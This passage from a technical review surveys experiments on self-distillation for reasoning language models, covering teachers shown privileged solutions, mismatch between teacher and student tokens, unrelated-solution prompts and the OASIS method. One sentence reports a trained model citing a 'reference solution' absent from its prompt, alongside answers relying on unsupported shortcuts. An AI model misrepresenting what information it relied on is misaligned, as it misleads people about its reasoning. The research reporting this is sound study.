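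The clearest sign of a mismatch of states is each student's divergence from the teacher on the student's own runs. For the cloned 4B student, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training went on. With DAgger-style sampling, it stayed near 0.10.

The teacher in these experiments is more capable than the student but sees only the same history, so the results are evidence about the effect of unfamiliar states, not of missing information.

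### A teacher that has read the solution

Hossain and colleagues measured how much a worked solution helps the teacher itself. They cut off a student's answers at points between 10% and 90% of their length and had the same model continue them with different additions to its prompt. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the correct result when the student's original answer had failed.

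| Added to the prompt | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the student) | 37% | 50% |
| The correct solution | 77% | 67% |
| Only the final answer | 61% | 59% |
| A solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 37% |
| An empty space for a solution | 37% | 41% |

When the student's original answer was correct, the 1.7B model finished correctly 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it, so there was little room for improvement. Seeing the solution therefore helps the teacher mainly on texts where the student has gone wrong, which is also where relabelling is supposed to help most.

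The student can't copy all of this advantage. As in robotics, the best copy averages the teacher's choices over everything the hidden information could be. Hossain and colleagues prove that this leaves a minimum loss of

$$I(a;\,z\mid s)$$

the mutual information between the teacher's next token $a$ and the solution $z$, given the text so far. It is zero only if knowing the solution wouldn't help anyone predict the teacher's next token.

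A maths problem determines its answer, unlike the delivery robot's image at the junction, which does not determine which corridor is open. A student with enough ability could therefore work the answer out, and the teacher's knowledge of it would no longer be an advantage. The choice of method or wording can still be unpredictable, because most problems have many valid solutions. How well the student can predict the answer itself depends in practice on how much it can work out by that point in the text. The results are consistent with this, since the larger model recovered more often by itself and the advantage from seeing the solution fell from 40 points to 17.

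Standard self-distillation also helped larger models less. It raised scores on three maths competitions by 3.1 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 2.0 at 4 billion and 0.1 at 8 billion.

### Targets outside the student's reach

A teacher that has been shown the solution may favour a token that makes no sense given what the student has seen, such as the final answer before the calculation that leads to it. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* measures this mismatch in two ways on 1,000 maths problems. It compares the teacher's 16 most probable tokens with the student's, and it calculates the support gap, which is the total probability the teacher gives to tokens that are implausible under the student.

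Tokens that are likely for the teacher only because it is shown the answer can dominate training. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5. If the student gives it 0.25, the token adds $0.5\log 2$, or 0.35, to the divergence. If the student gives it 0.0001, the token adds $0.5\log 5000$, or 4.3, about twelve times as much. Without a cap on each token's contribution, training therefore pushes the student hardest towards tokens it has no good reason to write. One model trained this way justified a step by citing a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt.

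Both measures rose towards the end of the student's text and were higher when the teacher had a longer solution. Li, Xue and colleagues instead found that teacher and student agreed more at later positions, but they used texts of up to 6,144 tokens from models that often write far more, so many of those texts were probably cut off before the final answer. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* uses a model that writes short solutions, and much of the late disagreement was close to the final answer.

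The proposed remedy uses two teachers. A partial teacher $\mu_{\text{part}}$ reads the first half of the solution, without the final answer, and a full teacher $\mu_{\text{full}}$ reads all of it. The student's target starts from the partial teacher and moves part of the way towards the full one:

$$\log \mu_\lambda = \log\mu_{\text{part}} + \lambda\,\big(\log\mu_{\text{full}}-\log\mu_{\text{part}}\big) - C$$

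$C$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The target is the partial teacher at $\lambda=0$ and the full teacher at $\lambda=1$. Suppose the student can either write the next step or announce the answer. If the partial teacher gives announcing the answer a probability of 1% and the full teacher gives it 80%, the target at $\lambda=0.6$ gives it 27%.

The model's average score over seven tests in maths, programming, chemistry and medicine was 58.2 before training, 65.2 after copying the partial teacher, 67.9 after copying the full teacher and 70.3 with the combined target. Answers that relied on unsupported shortcuts averaged 13.0 per checkpoint with the full teacher and 7.5 with the combined target.

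The maths scores look somewhat better than they should, because the reported 74.6 on one test matches the result for $\lambda=0.8$, while the 57.5 on the other matches the result for $\lambda=0.6$. With $\lambda=0.6$ for both, the lead over the full teacher would be 0.6 and 2.5 points, and with $\lambda=0.8$ it would be 3.6 and zero. The full teacher still leads the partial one, which suggests that the rest of the solution did help the student.

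### A perfect teacher that changes nothing

Keeping targets within the student's reach doesn't guarantee that they are useful. *PAST* proves that a teacher can succeed every time and still have no effect on its student. The proof uses the bit strings described at the start, which a checker accepts only if all $T$ bits are equal.

With $T=3$, a student that chooses each bit by a fair coin toss is equally likely to write any of the eight strings. Only 000 and 111 pass, so its success rate is $2/8$, and in general it is $2/2^T=2^{1-T}$. The teacher sees the student's finished string and labels every position with the string's last bit. If the student wrote 010, all three labels are 0, and if it wrote 011, all three are 1.

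Now consider what the student can learn after writing a first 0. The finished string is 000, 001, 010 or 011, so the label for the second bit is 0 in half of these cases and 1 in the other half. After 01, the string ends up as 010 or 011, and again the labels are split evenly. The same holds for any length, because the last bit $B$ is independent of the bits before it. At every position,

$$\bar\mu(a\mid s_t)=P(B=a\mid y_{<t})=\tfrac12=\pi(a\mid s_t)$$

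The average teacher is identical to the student, so training leaves the student unchanged.

The loss gives no hint of this. It splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(\mu\,\|\,\pi)\big]=I(a;z\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar\mu\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

and only the last term is something the student can learn. Here $z$ includes the finished string. The first term is $\log 2$, or 0.69 per bit, and the last is zero. Developers looking at the total would see a large disagreement and might conclude that the student has a lot to gain from its teacher.

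The student has all the information the task requires. It would pass every time if it tossed a coin for the first bit and then repeated its previous bit. Its whole loss in performance therefore comes from copying this particular teacher, unlike in the T-junction example, where missing information made some failures unavoidable.

Real advice rarely cancels out so exactly. *PAST* also gives a condition under which a teacher does help. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability that the student succeeds if it writes $a$ next and then carries on by itself. A small step towards the average teacher raises the student's success rate if

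$$\sum_a \big(\bar\mu(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q(s,a)$$

is positive on average over the states the student reaches. In the three-bit task, after a first 0, $Q$ is 1/2 for another 0 and zero for a 1. A label of 0 would add 1/4 to the sum and a label of 1 would subtract 1/4, so the two cancel. A2D, the method that Warrington and colleagues used to adapt a robot's teacher, also judges actions by what the student will achieve afterwards.

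*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) turns this idea into a standard for teachers. Copying the teacher should change the student in the same direction as learning from rewards would. One way to build such a teacher is to multiply each of the student's own token probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward the token leads to.

The method in *PAST* is less exact but easier to carry out. It gives the teacher the student's complete attempt as well as the solution, and trains the teacher before the student copies it. On correct attempts, the teacher learns to agree with the student. On failed attempts, it learns from rewards to find continuations that succeed, with a penalty for moving away from what the student would write. The scores below are averages over three maths competitions for a 1.7B model that scored 38.6% before training.

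| | Teacher not trained | Teacher trained |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher sees only the solution | 42.8% | 42.9% |
| Teacher also sees the student's attempt | 43.4% | 48.4% |

More information alone added 0.6 points and teacher training alone added 0.1, but together they added 5.6. Each method had three training runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined gain is 2.6 to 8.3 points. With a 4B model, the gain was only 0.8 points in a single run.

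### Does it have to be the right solution?

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested whether the student benefits because its teacher knows the answer, in which case a solution to a different problem should be useless. They replaced the solution in the teacher's prompt with an unrelated problem and its solution, and told the teacher that this example was not a hint for the current problem. An 8B model averaged 20.4% across three competitions before training, 31.1% after training with the matching solutions and 41.4% after training with the unrelated ones.

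In further tests on a 4B model, the teacher was given the same worked example throughout training. The model's average score was 18.7% before training and changed as follows.

| In the teacher's prompt | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| The right solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 26.1% |
| One algebra problem with a correct solution | 28.5% |
| The same problem with an error in the solution | 29.6% |
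| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| Only the final answer | 15.3% |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Nothing extra | 0.8% |

The student did best when the teacher read a flawed solution to an unrelated problem. Each row comes from a single training run, so the order of the top few rows means little, but the difference between them and the bottom rows is too large to ignore. The collapse in the last row is odd, because a teacher with exactly the student's prompt would at first agree with the student everywhere. Something else, perhaps the wording of the teacher's prompt, must have caused it.

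Other experiments seem to contradict parts of this. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the bare answer worked about as well as the full solution for 4B and 8B models. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) found that a 1.7B model still improved when its teacher was shown no solution.

Much of this disagreement comes from a setting called thinking mode. Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out long reasoning first, depending on a switch in the prompt. In both of those studies, the teacher was in thinking mode while the student answered directly, so their probabilities would differ even if neither had the solution. In the experiments with Ichihara and colleagues' 4B model, the teacher and student both answered directly. Li, Xue and colleagues also used the same mode for both when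 they compared different additions to the prompt.

The table shows the change in score from before training, in percentage points.

| Study | Teacher's mode | Nothing extra | Bare answer | Unrelated solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B | Different | +1.8 | +2.4 | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| Tian and colleagues, 4B | Different | not tested | +3.3 | not tested | +3.2 |
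| Ichihara and colleagues, 4B | Same | −17.9 | −3.4 | +7.4 | +4.4 |
| Li, Xue and colleagues, five models | Same | not tested | −3.7 | −0.7 | +0.9 |

When the teacher and student use different modes, every version helps, and showing the teacher the solution adds little to the gain from the mode itself. In a separate test by Li, Xue and colleagues, three models trained in direct mode with a thinking teacher gained 2.7 points in thinking mode when the teacher had the solution and 1.9 points when it did not. When the modes are the same, the bare answer hurts, and a full worked solution does better than the bare answer even if it belongs to another problem.

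This makes it unlikely that the student mainly learns the solution's content, since another problem's solution doesn't contain the current answer. More plausibly, a worked solution changes how the teacher writes, for example by making its steps more complete. This change of style is the same whichever solution the prompt contains, so it remains when the student averages over solutions, whereas advice specific to one answer tends to cancel out.

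Two other results support this. When Li, Xue and colleagues gave the teacher wrong final answers, a 1.7B student scored between 40.8% and 42.2%, compared with 39.9% when the answers were correct. Tian and colleagues found that, for a model of the same size, a description of the problem's category about 18 tokens long worked nearly as well as a 657-token solution (43.6% against 43.9%, from 35.9% before training). For their larger models, short descriptions of the category or the approach did slightly better than the full solution. These scores use the best checkpoint for each test, which inflates them all, but the short descriptions' advantage in the larger models remained when averaged over three training runs.

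A bigger disagreement between teacher and student also didn't predict a better student. The full solution produced the largest disagreement at every model size that Tian and colleagues tested, but it wasn't the best choice for the 4B or 8B model. Li, Xue and colleagues increased the disagreement further by adding a long record of someone's reasoning to the solution, and a 1.7B student's score then fell from 34.0% to 30.8%. One would expect both findings from the split of the loss in *PAST*, since extra detail can add mostly to the part that no student can learn.

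The right solution seems to contribute something. Zhang and colleagues compared six versions of the same solutions, from the bare answer to a complete record of the reasoning. A polished solution beat no solution by 1.3 points, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing six versions. Replacing either of two versions with text of the same length about another problem lowered the score by about 2 points, in single runs. For another model, SmolLM3, the complete reasoning added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end all versions had made the model worse than it was at the start. In these maths experiments, seeing the right solution added perhaps one or two points, and often nothing measurable. The gain could be larger in subjects where a solution contains facts that reasoning can't supply, but these studies didn't test that.

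### Which attempts to label

Hossain and colleagues stopped labelling failed attempts because much of the teacher's advantage on them is unattainable for the student. Their method, OASIS, has the student write eight answers to each problem, keeps the problems with at least one correct answer, and labels only the shortest correct one. The teacher's prompt contains another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one, instead of a written solution. The only privileged information left is the final answer, which a program uses to check the attempts.

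OASIS raised scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes, including the 8B model, which had gained almost nothing from standard self-distillation. It also required generating sixteen times as many answers per training step. In standard self-distillation with the 1.7B model, 62% of the student's attempts reached the length limit without giving an answer, so the labels on those attempts never showed the student how to finish. This may explain the gains from OASIS, which would otherwise be surprising if relabelling is meant to teach recovery from mistakes, as it was in the kart game.

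Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, keep the failed attempts and change what the teacher reads. The student attempts each problem several times. The teacher's prompt contains the shortest correct attempt, and the teacher labels the opening of the longest failed one. The student learns from both these labels and GRPO's rewards. The labels' weight is proportional to $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeeded, so they count most when the student gets a problem right about half the time.

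This beat GRPO alone for all three model sizes in all three competitions. The 8B model averaged 65.6%, compared with 64.0% for GRPO and 64.8% for self-distillation with written solutions. For the smaller models, written solutions worked better overall, perhaps because those models' own correct attempts were less reliable.

The student's attempts can matter more than the teacher's prompt. Zhang and colleagues kept the same problems, solutions and thinking teacher but trained the student on long attempts in thinking mode instead of short direct answers. Halfway through training, the gains had turned into losses for both families of models. Only the first 1,024 tokens of each attempt had labels, but labelling more made no clear difference after the same number of training steps.

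Self-distillation takes far less compute than learning from rewards. Li, Xue and colleagues trained a 1.7B model for 50 steps with self-distillation and with GRPO, a reward-based method. Self-distillation took 0.7 GPU hours and raised the maths score from 34.0% to 38.0%, while GRPO took 114 GPU hours and raised it to 37.1%. For an 8B model, however, the score fell from 64.1% to 60.8% with self-distillation and only to 63.4% with GRPO. The largest drop was in a 4B model that had just learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning, whose score fell from 34.7% to 2.0% with self-distillation. Its answers became more than twice as long, and almost none still gave a result in the required format.
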